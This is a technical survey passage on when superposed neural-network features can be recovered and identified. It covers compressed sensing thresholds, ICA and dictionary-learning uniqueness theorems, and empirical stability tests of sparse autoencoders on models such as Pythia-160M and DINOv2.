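| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.133 | 0.385 | 0.558 |

For 1,536 random directions in 768 dimensions, d/n is 0.5. Basis pursuit recovers every nonnegative code with up to about 102 active features, and most with up to about 428. With the same numbers of features and dimensions, antipodal pairs guarantee recovery only when 1 feature is active, and allow it for 99% of codes with 6 active features.

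The running example has d/n = 0.1875. Interpolating between the rows gives a threshold of about 45 active features for recovering every code of either sign, and about 58 for every nonnegative code. The thresholds for recovering most codes are about 180 and 240, respectively. The restricted isometry argument could not guarantee recovery of 40 active features from random directions at this width, but these thresholds suggest that basis pursuit recovers them on every input. For codes of either sign, 40 is only slightly below the threshold of 45, and thresholds for infinitely large n are only a guide at n = 4,096.

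Donoho and Tanner tested the weak thresholds experimentally. With n = 200, they solved 50 random problems for each of 1,600 combinations of d/n and k/d, and the change from success to failure closely followed the predicted curve. The change was steep but not abrupt, as expected for such a small n. Experiments with n = 10,000 and between 10 and 100 dimensions also agreed with the theory. Donoho and Tanner could not test the strong thresholds this way because checking every support appears to be NP-hard.

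When features greatly outnumber dimensions, most codes are recoverable up to about

k = d/(2·ln(n/d))

and the threshold for every code is lower by a factor of about e, or 2.7. The price of covering the worst case is therefore only a constant factor for random directions with basis pursuit. For antipodal pairs, it is the difference between a number that grows like √d and a number that stays at 1. Knowing that values are nonnegative helps noticeably at moderate ratios, but Donoho and Tanner found that the advantage disappears to first order as d/n approaches zero.

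### Why training produces shapes with collisions

Training minimises average squared error, which is very different from recovering every input. When features are rare, inputs with a single active feature largely determine the geometry, and two features with opposite directions never cancel each other on such inputs.

If each feature is active 5% of the time, the average squared error of an antipodal pair, p²/6, is only 0.0004 per feature, even with the occasional cancellation. Leaving a feature out and always guessing its average gives 0.016, about 38 times as much.

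The average error per feature does not depend on how many other pairs the layer contains, but the chance that an input contains at least one collision grows with the number of pairs. In a 30-dimensional layer of such pairs, 7% of inputs contain a collision, compared with 85% in a 768-dimensional layer. The average error is therefore a poor measure of how often the layer recovers a whole input correctly.

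R², which Shi and colleagues use to define recovery of a feature, can also be high when many inputs contain features that cancel. With 1,536 features in pairs, each equal to 1 on 2.6% of inputs and 0 otherwise, an average of 40 are active per input. The ReLU readout explains 97% of each feature's variance, but on about 41% of inputs, both features in at least one pair are active and cancel.

Training can produce an arrangement of features that allows recovery of fewer inputs than another arrangement would. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on five features in two dimensions. When features were active 20% of the time, the network stored the four most important as antipodal pairs and left out the fifth. At 10%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. With the best decoder, the pentagon would already allow exact recovery of 84% of inputs at 20%, compared with 74% for the two pairs, which lose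 the fifth feature whenever it is active. The loss, however, gives that feature less weight than the others and penalises the positive interference in a pentagon, which a single ReLU step cannot remove completely.

The restriction to one ReLU step matters for large layers too. Random directions are far better than antipodal pairs for basis pursuit, but the networks cannot run it, and pairs can be better for one ReLU step on typical inputs. With 1,536 features in 768 dimensions and 40 of them active at value 1, random directions give about five mistakes per input under the Gaussian approximation to the interference, even with the best single threshold. Pairs give about one, since an average of 0.5 pairs cancel and each loses two features.

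Correlations between features can make collisions rarer than these calculations suggest. Features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other, so they can share a dimension without cancelling. In the octahedron that Elhage and colleagues found, each of the two sets of three correlated features spans a face, so the network can represent all three features in a set at once. Collisions occur only when both sets are active.

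### The original comparison with compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues discussed compressed sensing and chose to decode with the transpose of W partly because they expected W to be almost orthonormal in the sense of Candès and Tao, which is the idea behind restricted isometry. They also pointed out that the interference in a linear network is the sum of squared overlaps, while coherence is the largest overlap. For example, an antipodal pair has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, but the sum of its squared overlaps is as small as two unit directions in one dimension allow.

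Their main argument uses compressed sensing to limit superposition. The toy network solves a similar problem with a much weaker decoder, so if no algorithm can recover sparse vectors from fewer than some number of dimensions, the network can't either. In several standard settings, recovery requires

d ≥ c·k·ln(n/k)

for some constant c. For fixed k, this still allows n to grow exponentially with d. But if each feature is active with probability p, then k is about pn, and the requirement becomes

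d ≥ c·n·p·ln(1/p)

The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a factor that depends on how rare the features are. At p = 0.01, the limit is about 22/c features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues note that ln(1/p) is the information gained by learning that a feature is active, so the right-hand side is roughly the information needed to specify the support.

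Their appendix proves a formal version of this. The theorem assumes that the network reconstructs every k-sparse input to within a small error and that its encoder has the restricted isometry property. The proof obtains an exact sparse code by keeping the network's k largest outputs and adjusting their values until they reproduce the activation. The network then counts as a compressed-sensing algorithm, so an earlier lower bound by Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff applies.

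The trained polytopes violate these assumptions once k exceeds the limits in the first table. For example, an antipodal pair has δ₂ = 1 and a triangle has δ₃ = 1. The theorem limits how many features a network could store if it recovered every sparse input, which the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained do not do.

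## Identifying the directions themselves from activations

All the guarantees so far take W as known. For a trained network, researchers have to infer both the directions and the feature values from activation vectors alone. This requires an assumption about how features become active, since any dictionary that spans the space can reproduce any activations. Theorists have mostly assumed that features are either independent or sparse, and the two assumptions lead to different conditions on the directions.

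### Independent features

In 2004 Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showed that, in ICA, the distribution of h determines W up to order and scale if no feature has a Gaussian distribution and no two directions are parallel. This holds even when features outnumber dimensions. The result has no coherence condition, so two directions may be a hundredth of a degree apart. *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* (2005), also by Eriksson and Koivunen, extended the theory to complex numbers.

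For features with bounded values, a short proof uses cumulants. These are combinations of moments that add when independent quantities add. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and for a Gaussian all the later ones are zero. For any vector u, the r-th cumulant of ⟨u, h⟩ is

Σᵢ κᵣ(xᵢ)·⟨u, wᵢ⟩ʳ

where κᵣ(xᵢ) is the r-th cumulant of feature i. Suppose that a second dictionary, also with independent features, gives the same distribution of activations. Its sum must then equal this one for every u and every r. Once r reaches the total number of directions in the two dictionaries, the r-th powers of ⟨u, w⟩ for non-parallel directions w are linearly independent functions of u, so they cannot cancel one another. If some wᵢ were parallel to nothing in the second dictionary, κᵣ(xᵢ) would therefore have to be zero for every large r. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, only a Gaussian or a constant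 has this property. So every wᵢ is parallel to a direction in the second dictionary, and the same argument works the other way round.

Gaussian noise in the activations affects only the first two cumulants, so the proof still works. But for two dictionaries of 4,096 directions, the proof uses cumulants of order 8,192, which nobody could estimate from data. The theorem shows what unlimited activations would determine, but gives no estimate of how many are enough.

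No two corners of the triangle, tetrahedron, pentagon or square antiprism lie on the same line through the center, so ICA identifies all their directions if the features are independent. This includes the pentagon, even though no decoder can recover two arbitrary active features from it. Eriksson and Koivunen treat identifying W (identifiability) and recovering the sources (separability) as separate problems.

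The antipodal pair fails even this mild condition, because 1 and −1 are parallel. Wang and Seigal show that any two parallel columns can be merged into one column with a single combined source, without changing the distribution of the data. In a 768-dimensional layer of antipodal pairs, ICA would therefore find 768 lines and assign one feature to each, although the network has two features per line.

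As in the one-dimensional example at the start, requiring nonnegative values restores the missing directions. It does not determine how often each feature is active. If both features are 0 or 1, then

x₁ − x₂ = (1 − x₂) − (1 − x₁)

and two features that are rarely active give exactly the same activations as two that are nearly always active. Sparsity settles this. If each feature is active on fewer than half of the inputs, the distribution of h determines the distribution of each feature, because the logarithm of its characteristic function splits into a part that comes only from positive values and a part that comes only from negative ones. We can then know the directions of both features and how often each is active, and still be unable to tell "both" from "neither" on a given input.

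When one source may be Gaussian, Wang and Seigal also require that no linear combination of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ equals bbᵀ for any new direction b. The tetrahedron meets this condition, but the triangle does not, because its three matrices span all the symmetric 2-by-2 matrices. The counterexamples, however, need other sources to have a Gaussian component, and a feature that is often exactly zero cannot have one.

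Independence is a much more doubtful assumption for real features than non-Gaussianity. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with weaker conditions on means, roughly that the value of one source does not change the expected value of another. It proves that dropping any one of these conditions makes the model unidentifiable. The result applies when there are as many sources as dimensions, and extending it to other cases, including superposition, is an open problem.

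### Sparse features and varied supports

Dictionary learning assumes sparse codes instead of independent ones. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves the main uniqueness theorem. The theorem assumes the spark condition, that no two k-sparse codes produce the same activation. Given enough suitable activations, any dictionary of n directions that gives each activation a k-sparse code must then match the true dictionary up to order and scale, and its codes must match the true codes in the same way.

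With k = 1, every activation lies on the line of a single feature direction. One activation per feature is enough, because any other dictionary that fits the activations must have one of its n directions on each of the n lines. With k = 2, activations in which features 1 and 2 are active lie in a plane. If there are enough of them, several must combine the same pair of directions from the other dictionary, so that pair spans the same plane. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1, which isolates w₁. For larger k, the proof repeats this step, intersecting larger subspaces until only single directions are left.

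The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved an earlier version with k + 1 activations for every possible support, or about 10⁹⁸ in the running example. They also assumed that the competing dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that its codes are spread over all supports. Hillar and Sommer dropped both assumptions but needed about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ activations. If the feature values are random, k + 1 activations per support are again enough. Hillar and Sommer note that in computer experiments dictionary learning succeeds with much less data than these bounds require.

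*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that not all the supports are necessary. Its theorem needs only a collection of supports that meets three conditions. First, the collection must separate the features, meaning that for every feature i, the supports containing i have only i in common. This is called the singleton intersection property. Second, every feature must belong to the same number r of supports. Third, the directions in any two of these supports, taken together, must be linearly independent.

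A small collection of supports can do this. If we arrange 4,096 features in a 64-by-64 grid, we can use each row and each column as a support of size 64. Each feature is the only one that its row and column share, so these 128 supports are enough to separate all the features. The proof still requires an astronomical number of activations within each support, because it allows for a competing dictionary whose support changes from one activation to the next. For k = 40 and 4,096 overlapping supports, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ activations in total. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with small collections, the probability of success rose quickly towards one with a small fraction of the activations that the bound requires.

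Their theorem also holds with noise, where the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise, and when the guess of n is wrong. If the learned dictionary has e extra directions, it still contains at least n − (r − 1)e of the true ones. For the grid, where r = 2, a dictionary with 100 extra directions contains at least 3,996 of the 4,096 true directions. If each feature belongs to 40 supports, so that r = 40, the theorem guarantees only 196.

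Some dictionaries that fail the spark condition are still identifiable, because independence is required only within pairs of supports that occur in the collection. For example, Garfinkle and Hillar take five perpendicular directions and a sixth equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. With k = 2, some codes are ambiguous, but all six directions can be found if the data contain enough activations from each pair of neighbours in the cyclic order 1 to 6.

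The trained polytopes are a similar case. Suppose a layer consists of many triangles in perpendicular planes, and enough inputs activate at most one feature from each triangle. The supports of any two such inputs together contain at most two corners of any triangle, and two corners are linearly independent. If these supports separate the features, the data determine every direction, even though three active features in one triangle cancel. The same reasoning covers tetrahedra, pentagons and antiprisms, but not antipodal pairs, whose two directions are linearly dependent.

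### Features that always occur together

If features 1 and 2 are always active together, every support that contains one also contains the other, and the singleton intersection property fails. This is a limit on what the data contain, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. For any number a,

x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = x₁(w₁ + a·w₂) + (x₂ − a·x₁)w₂

The right side describes the same activations with a different first direction. It also uses two active features unless x₂ happens to equal a·x₁, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true description. The data determine the plane that contains the two directions, but not where in the plane they lie.

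Nonnegativity excludes only the values of a for which x₂ − a·x₁ is sometimes negative. If feature 2 always has at least half the value of feature 1, every a between 0 and ½ remains possible. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the values themselves, for example that they vary independently while both features are active. If the values keep a fixed ratio, so that x₂ = c·x₁, no such assumption helps, because the activations contain only the single direction w₁ + c·w₂ and no method can separate the two features.

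### Algorithms with proofs

A uniqueness theorem does not give a method for finding the dictionary. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives a four-step algorithm that provably finds it in polynomial time.

1. Take the inner product of every pair of activation vectors. If the two inputs share an active feature, the product is usually large, and otherwise it is usually small.
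2. Draw a graph that links the pairs with large products, and find overlapping clusters in it. Each cluster contains the inputs on which one particular feature is active.
3. Within each cluster, find the direction in which the activations vary most. This is approximately the feature's direction.
4. Improve all the directions together by alternating between estimating the codes and updating the dictionary.

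The first step limits k. Two inputs with no feature in common have k² pairs of active features, one from each input. If each pair contributes an overlap of about 1/√d with a random sign, the total is typically about k/√d. In the running example this is 1.44, whereas a shared feature of value 1 contributes only 1, so the test cannot work at k = 40. Arora and colleagues assume that k is at most a small constant times 1/(μ·log d) and somewhat below √n. Even with a constant of 1, the first condition allows at most 4.6 active features at the Welch bound and less than one for random directions.

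The main theorem also assumes that the values of active features average zero, which rules out nonnegative features, and that no small group of features is active together much more often than chance. A second theorem drops the zero-average assumption and allows stronger correlations, but requires k to be at most about d^¼, which is about 5 for 768 dimensions.

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) studies the lasso objective with both the dictionary and the codes unknown, which practitioners often minimise. It proves that this objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary if the cumulative coherence μ₁(k) is at most ¼. The active values don't have to be independent, and the data may contain noise and some outliers. In the running example, the condition allows k = 7 at the Welch bound and k = 1 for random directions. The guarantee is also limited because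 training may end in a different local minimum.

The table compares these results for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The last column gives the amount of data from each formula at k = 40, ignoring unknown constants, even where the theorem doesn't allow that many active features.

| Result | Condition on the directions | Largest k covered | Activations in the formula at k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
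| Overcomplete ICA | No two parallel | Any | No formula |
| Hillar and Sommer | All k-sparse codes unique | 384 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Independent within any two supports used | 384 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Cumulative coherence at most ¼ | 1 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Arora and colleagues | Coherence below about 1/(k·log d) | Below 1 | 5 × 10⁷ |

The data determine many dictionaries that violate the conditions in the last two rows, so the proofs need those conditions, but identifying the dictionary does not always require them. Later work also got past the √d limit. Arora and colleagues cite an algorithm that uses a hierarchy of convex relaxations to find an approximate dictionary with k almost proportional to d, in slightly more than polynomial time. Gribonval and colleagues expected that restricted isometry could replace coherence in their argument and allow a much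 larger k. Every algorithm does need supports that separate the features, unless it assumes something else about the features' values. The huge numbers in the second and third rows seem to come mostly from counting the worst case, though nobody has determined how much data is necessary.

### A theory of atomic features

These theorems compare the true dictionary with others of the same size, or slightly larger. A sparse autoencoder usually has the wrong size, because nobody knows how many features a language model has. In October 2026 Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) addressed this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Their single postulate is that h = Wx for nonnegative, k-sparse x and unit directions that satisfy

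‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

for some fixed γ above zero. This is the lower half of restricted isometry. It keeps different sparse codes apart and places no limit on how much W may lengthen a vector. For the 80 heavily overlapping random directions considered earlier, the largest eigenvalue of about 2.4 is now harmless, and the smallest, about 0.37, would permit γ up to 0.6. Antipodal pairs violate the postulate at k = 1, and triangles at k = 2.

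The uniqueness theorem also assumes richness, which means that for every possible support of size k, the values that occur on it do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than k active features per input. With n directions and k active features, only the true dictionary works. A dictionary with fewer than n directions needs at least 2k active features on some input. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". Describing a lone tree then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the shorter vocabulary makes some descriptions longer.

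Richness is a much stronger assumption than the singleton intersection property. It requires all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports in the running example to occur, including absurd combinations of topics. It also requires infinitely many inputs on each support, since any finite set of vectors fits into finitely many lines. The number of texts of a given maximum length is finite, so the assumption can hold only as an idealisation. The theorem also considers only competitors that satisfy the lower restricted isometry condition, which training an autoencoder does not enforce.

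Their second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. Consider a learned dictionary of size m, smaller than n, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. For some constant C, it contains a close match for every feature with

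pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Under the principle, supports can differ in probability, but whenever one feature is active, any other must be absent with at least some fixed probability. The values on each support must also be well spread. The proof shows that if the learned dictionary accurately reproduces the activations on a true support, some group of its directions must span nearly the same subspace as the true directions in that support. Intersecting such subspaces isolates single directions, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

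If the i-th most common feature has a share proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then T(m) is proportional to m^(1−α), and the condition holds, guaranteeing recovery, for about the first m^(1−1/α) features. With α = 2 and m = 4,096, that is 64 features times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered a much larger proportion of features in simulations, so the bound is probably loose.

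A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "jazz" is active only when its parent "music" is. This makes the child's direction ambiguous. Adding λ times the child's value to the parent's value, and subtracting λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction, leaves every activation unchanged. Each feature is still active on the same inputs, so the theorem guarantees that we can recover when parents and children are active, but not their directions.

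### Testing the theory on dictionaries of different sizes

Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two models that turn text into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096). They used 90 million texts, nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and between 32 and 128 active features.

If the recovery principle is right, features that a small dictionary finds should reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing features by the inputs on which they are active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

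Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the features that occur in both datasets. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of size 16,384 on five collections of text, some of which had no datasets in common. Between 26% and 59% of directions had matches, depending on the pair of collections. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data, the share was at most 15% and typically 1%.

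A test of hierarchies measured how well single learned features picked out word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of the hierarchy, average accuracy was highest in the dictionaries of size 65,536 or 131,072. In some cases a parent feature disappeared as the dictionaries grew, then came back. For example, a small dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a", dictionaries of intermediate size had only separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones. The disappearance did not occur when the smaller dictionaries had as many active features (k) as the largest, so it may come mainly from setting k too low.

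These results count against the view that larger dictionaries only split features into finer pieces. They are weaker evidence that the persistent directions are ones the model itself uses. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far too close to be chance in 3,072 dimensions, but two directions that far apart can still represent different things. Dictionaries of different sizes can also make the same mistake, such as merging two features that nearly always occur together. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 of 131,072 features matched, meaning their activity had a correlation of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

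### What an autoencoder can learn

A sparse autoencoder has to compute its codes in one step, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that this generally prevents full recovery. They analyse an autoencoder without biases that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. When the true directions form antipodal pairs or polygons, they find that the true dictionary W minimises the reconstruction loss, so the autoencoder encodes feature values x as ReLU(WᵀWx). For an antipodal pair, values of 1 and 0.8 become 0.2 and 0. For a triangle, values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0. The autoencoder recovers the true values for every input only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when practically every input has at most one active feature.

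This is consistent with Peng and colleagues. In both examples the autoencoder has exactly the right directions and only the values are wrong. The errors come from collisions that no decoder can resolve, which the postulate of Peng and colleagues excludes. The result is a problem for layers made of the small trained polytopes, but it has little bearing on dictionaries that keep sparse codes apart.

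Cui and colleagues also state that under extreme sparsity the true dictionary is the only minimiser. This fails for a layer of antipodal pairs with a plain ReLU and no sparsity penalty. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, any d perpendicular directions and their opposites reproduce every activation exactly. For example, in two dimensions, rotating the four true directions by 45 degrees still gives zero loss, even if the network never activates two features at once. The rotated directions use two active features instead of one, so only a limit or penalty on the number of active features rules them out.

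*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the true dictionary meets four conditions, any other dictionary that meets them and fits the same data either agrees with the true one or splits some of its features into several. The conditions are that k stays constant as n grows, the coherence tends to zero, active values are not too small on average, and features rarely co-occur. Specifically, among the inputs on which one feature is active, the share on which any particular other feature is also active must be far below 1/√n. The theorem does not require n to be known.

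They also prove that a particular training method finds the features when the directions are random. Each autoencoder neuron has a negative bias, set so that the neuron responds to only a small share of inputs. A neuron that starts slightly aligned with one feature responds more often when that feature is active. Each update moves its weights towards the inputs it responded to, which strengthens the alignment. After a constant number of updates, every feature has a neuron that points almost exactly along its direction.

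The theorem requires about n·(1/q)^k neurons when the active features have equal strength, where q is the share of inputs to which each neuron responds. For the running example, this is more than 10⁷⁷ neurons, even with the largest q that the theorem allows. Much of this number comes from treating neurons as if they learned separately. In an ordinary autoencoder, once one neuron has learned a feature, the feature largely disappears from the remaining error, which weakens the training signal for other neurons to learn it. In simulations with this interaction and few active features, Chen and colleagues recovered the features with only a few times as many neurons as features.

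The proof's limit on co-occurrence also appeared in a simulation with 256 features, 48 dimensions and three active features per input, where the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 6%. This threshold drops to 1.6% for 4,096 features and 0.28% for 131,072. With 40 of 4,096 features active at random, any given pair already co-occurs at a rate of 0.95%, and related words such as "December" and "Christmas" are likely to far exceed these thresholds. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition allows two features to occur together on most inputs, as long as enough inputs contain each without the other. Whether any practical training method can identify features when co-occurrence falls in the wide range between these two conditions is an open question.

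## Whether dictionaries learned from trained networks meet the conditions

Researchers cannot read a language model's feature directions directly from its weights, so they test the recovery conditions on dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from its activations. The coherence condition cannot guarantee recovery of the 40 active features in the running example, because no set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions satisfies it for more than 15. Restricted isometry might still guarantee recovery for 40, but checking it is impractical. Nelson and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that concerns only the supports found in the data.

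### Restricted isometry on the supports that occur

Take two inputs at random, and let S be the set of features active on at least one of them. In the running example S has at most 80 members. A dictionary has the approximate restricted isometry property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x that is zero outside S, and if this holds for practically every pair of inputs. The union of two supports matters because the difference between two codes lies on it. Groups of directions that never arise in this way can be badly conditioned without doing harm. In exchange, the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the data.

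The earlier theorem of Nelson and colleagues, that two encoders can share a dictionary and still disagree about which features are active, uses a dictionary that violates this condition. It contains k perpendicular directions and two more unit vectors in the plane of the last two of these. Any point in that plane is a combination of either pair, so an encoder can swap one pair for the other without changing the reconstruction or using more features. The remaining directions all lie in the subspace spanned by the k perpendicular ones. With the sizes of the running example, 4,096 directions would lie in 40 dimensions. A dictionary trained on real activations is likely to be far less crowded, and the theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

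Their positive theorem compares two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations. Both must satisfy the approximate condition for some δ below 1 and reconstruct every activation to within ε. For each direction, the data must include two supports that have only that direction in common, which is the singleton intersection property again. The values on each support must also vary in all k dimensions. The two dictionaries then match up to order and sign, and matched directions differ by at most

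2(1 + 2/α)·η, where η = 2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ζ measures how varied the values are. It is the smallest singular value of a matrix of k codes that share one support in the first autoencoder and one in the second. The difference between the codes also shrinks in proportion to ε. The proof isolates single directions by intersecting subspaces, as Garfinkle and Hillar's proof does.

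The theorem applies only if (1 + 2/α)η is at most √(1 − δ)/4. For k = 40 and activations of length one, as in the experiments, this requires a reconstruction error ε below 0.007, whatever δ and ζ are. The best autoencoder for Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.4, more than 50 times the limit. The theorem therefore covers only near-perfect reconstruction and gives no guarantee for these dictionaries.

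While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied values was too weak, because it did not ensure that the varied codes also shared a support in the second autoencoder. The repaired proof divides the codes on one support among all the supports the second autoencoder might use. The running example has 3 × 10⁹⁶ of these, so the value of ζ that the proof guarantees is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. This value is so small because it comes from a worst-case count, as do the sample sizes in the dictionary-learning theorems.

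### What the conditioning score measures

To measure how well a dictionary meets the condition, Nelson and colleagues use a score. For a group S of unit directions whose Gram matrix has eigenvalues λᵢ, it is

(1/|S|)·Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)² = (1/|S|)·Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The right-hand side is each direction's total squared overlap with the others, averaged over the group. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or 0.103. A hypothetical set at the Welch bound would give 0.084.

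The standard autoencoder's dictionary for Pythia scored 0.183. The typical overlap within its groups is therefore about 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. When Nelson and colleagues added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the score fell to 0.114, about a tenth above the score for random directions.

A low score does not imply a small δ, because the score averages over all 80 eigenvalues, while δ depends on the one farthest from 1. For example, a group of 78 mutually perpendicular directions and two identical ones perpendicular to the rest has eigenvalues 0, 2 and seventy-eight 1s. It scores 0.025, a quarter of the random value, but its δ is 1, and no decoder can tell the two identical directions apart. A group with a score of 0.114 could even have an eigenvalue 3 away from 1. Random directions have no such defects, but a typical group of 80 still has a δ of about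 0.75.

The reported score also averages over inputs, while the condition has to hold for practically all pairs of inputs. Each group consists of the 80 directions that respond most strongly to a single input, before the encoder discards all but 40, so it isn't a union of two observed supports. Nelson and colleagues chose these groups as hard cases because directions that respond to the same input are likely to overlap, but that doesn't guarantee the groups include the worst pairs of supports.

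The paper's abstract states that the learned dictionaries satisfy an approximate restricted isometry condition. The measurements support the weaker claim that directions responding to the same input overlap somewhat more than random ones on average, and only slightly more after regularisation. Computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of each observed group's Gram matrix would test the condition itself, and takes a few milliseconds for an 80-by-80 matrix.

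### Stability in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained each kind of autoencoder several times with different random seeds. They matched the directions from each pair of runs and recorded the average absolute cosine between matched directions. For each input, they also divided the number of features active in both runs by the number active in at least one. They then repeated this second comparison with orthogonal matching pursuit in place of the encoder.

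All the dictionaries have the same dimensions as the running example. The standard autoencoder (TopK) keeps the 40 largest responses and allows no negative values. The signed one (AbsTopK) keeps the 40 largest in absolute value. The third adds the penalty on the score, and the fourth also has an encoder that refines its code in five steps. DINOv2 is an image model.

| Activations | Autoencoder | Squared error | Score | Cosine between runs | Shared features, encoder | Shared features, matching pursuit |
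|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | Standard | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | Signed | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | Signed, penalty | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | Signed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
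| | Signed, penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2 | Standard | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | Signed | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | Signed, penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| | Signed, penalty, five steps | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

The artificial data favour the signed versions, because the true values have both signs and a standard autoencoder would need two directions for each feature. With signed values, the dictionary is already stable enough that matching pursuit selects nearly the same features in both runs, but the one-step encoder cannot do this. The five-step encoder can. Its runs agree and reconstruct the data almost perfectly, so they have very probably found the true directions. They used 82 million activations, whereas Garfinkle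 and Hillar's theorem requires about 10¹⁰¹.

In a second artificial dataset, whose true directions form clusters, the penalty lowered the score from 0.229 to 0.095 and improved the agreement between encoders from 0.393 to 0.497. The five-step version did much better, with an agreement of 0.873 and an eighth of the error. Its score was still the worst of the three, at 0.230, probably because directions that match clustered features have to overlap.

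On Pythia, the penalty made the features that matching pursuit selects more stable and those that the encoder selects less stable. The five-step encoder reconstructed best but was the least stable, and Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to difficulties in training. Even in the most stable version, the average cosine between partners is 0.873, an angle of about 29 degrees, and runs share roughly 31 of the 40 active features. With directions this far apart, better conditioning alone can't make the codes match.

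### Opposed pairs of directions

Many dictionaries violate low coherence more obviously, by containing pairs of opposite directions. A standard autoencoder allows only nonnegative values, so it needs two such directions to represent a quantity that can vary either way. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) made this argument in *AbsTopK*, using male and female as the example, and proposed the signed autoencoder as a remedy. They found that it reduced reconstruction error on four language models, but Nelson and colleagues found slightly higher error on both of the models they tested.

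In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They paired each learned feature with the one that maximises the product of two cosines, one between the encoder vectors and one between the dictionary directions. For most features active on more than 30% of tokens, this product exceeded 0.9, so both cosines must exceed 0.9 in size. Sun and colleagues saw no near-duplicates, so the paired features point in nearly opposite directions. A dictionary with even one such pair has a coherence above 0.9, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active.

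The pairs are also a problem for approximate restricted isometry. If each member of a pair is active on 30% of inputs and the two are never active together, two random inputs have an 18% chance of activating different members. The union of the inputs' supports then contains both members, so δ is at least 0.9.

These pairs have the same geometry as the antipodal pairs in toy networks but arise for a different reason. The toy pairs consist of unrelated, rare features, while the autoencoder pairs occur among features that are active very often and seem to be the positive and negative halves of one quantity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) supports this with an exact solution for an autoencoder that encodes a single number. The best autoencoder has one direction if the number is sparse and two opposed directions if it is dense. The paper also notes that the pairs disappear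 when values can have either sign.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the frequent features are artefacts of training. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from Gemma's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer frequent features. Removing an equal number of other directions did not have this effect. The subspace therefore reflects something in the model, although the autoencoder introduces the division into opposed halves.

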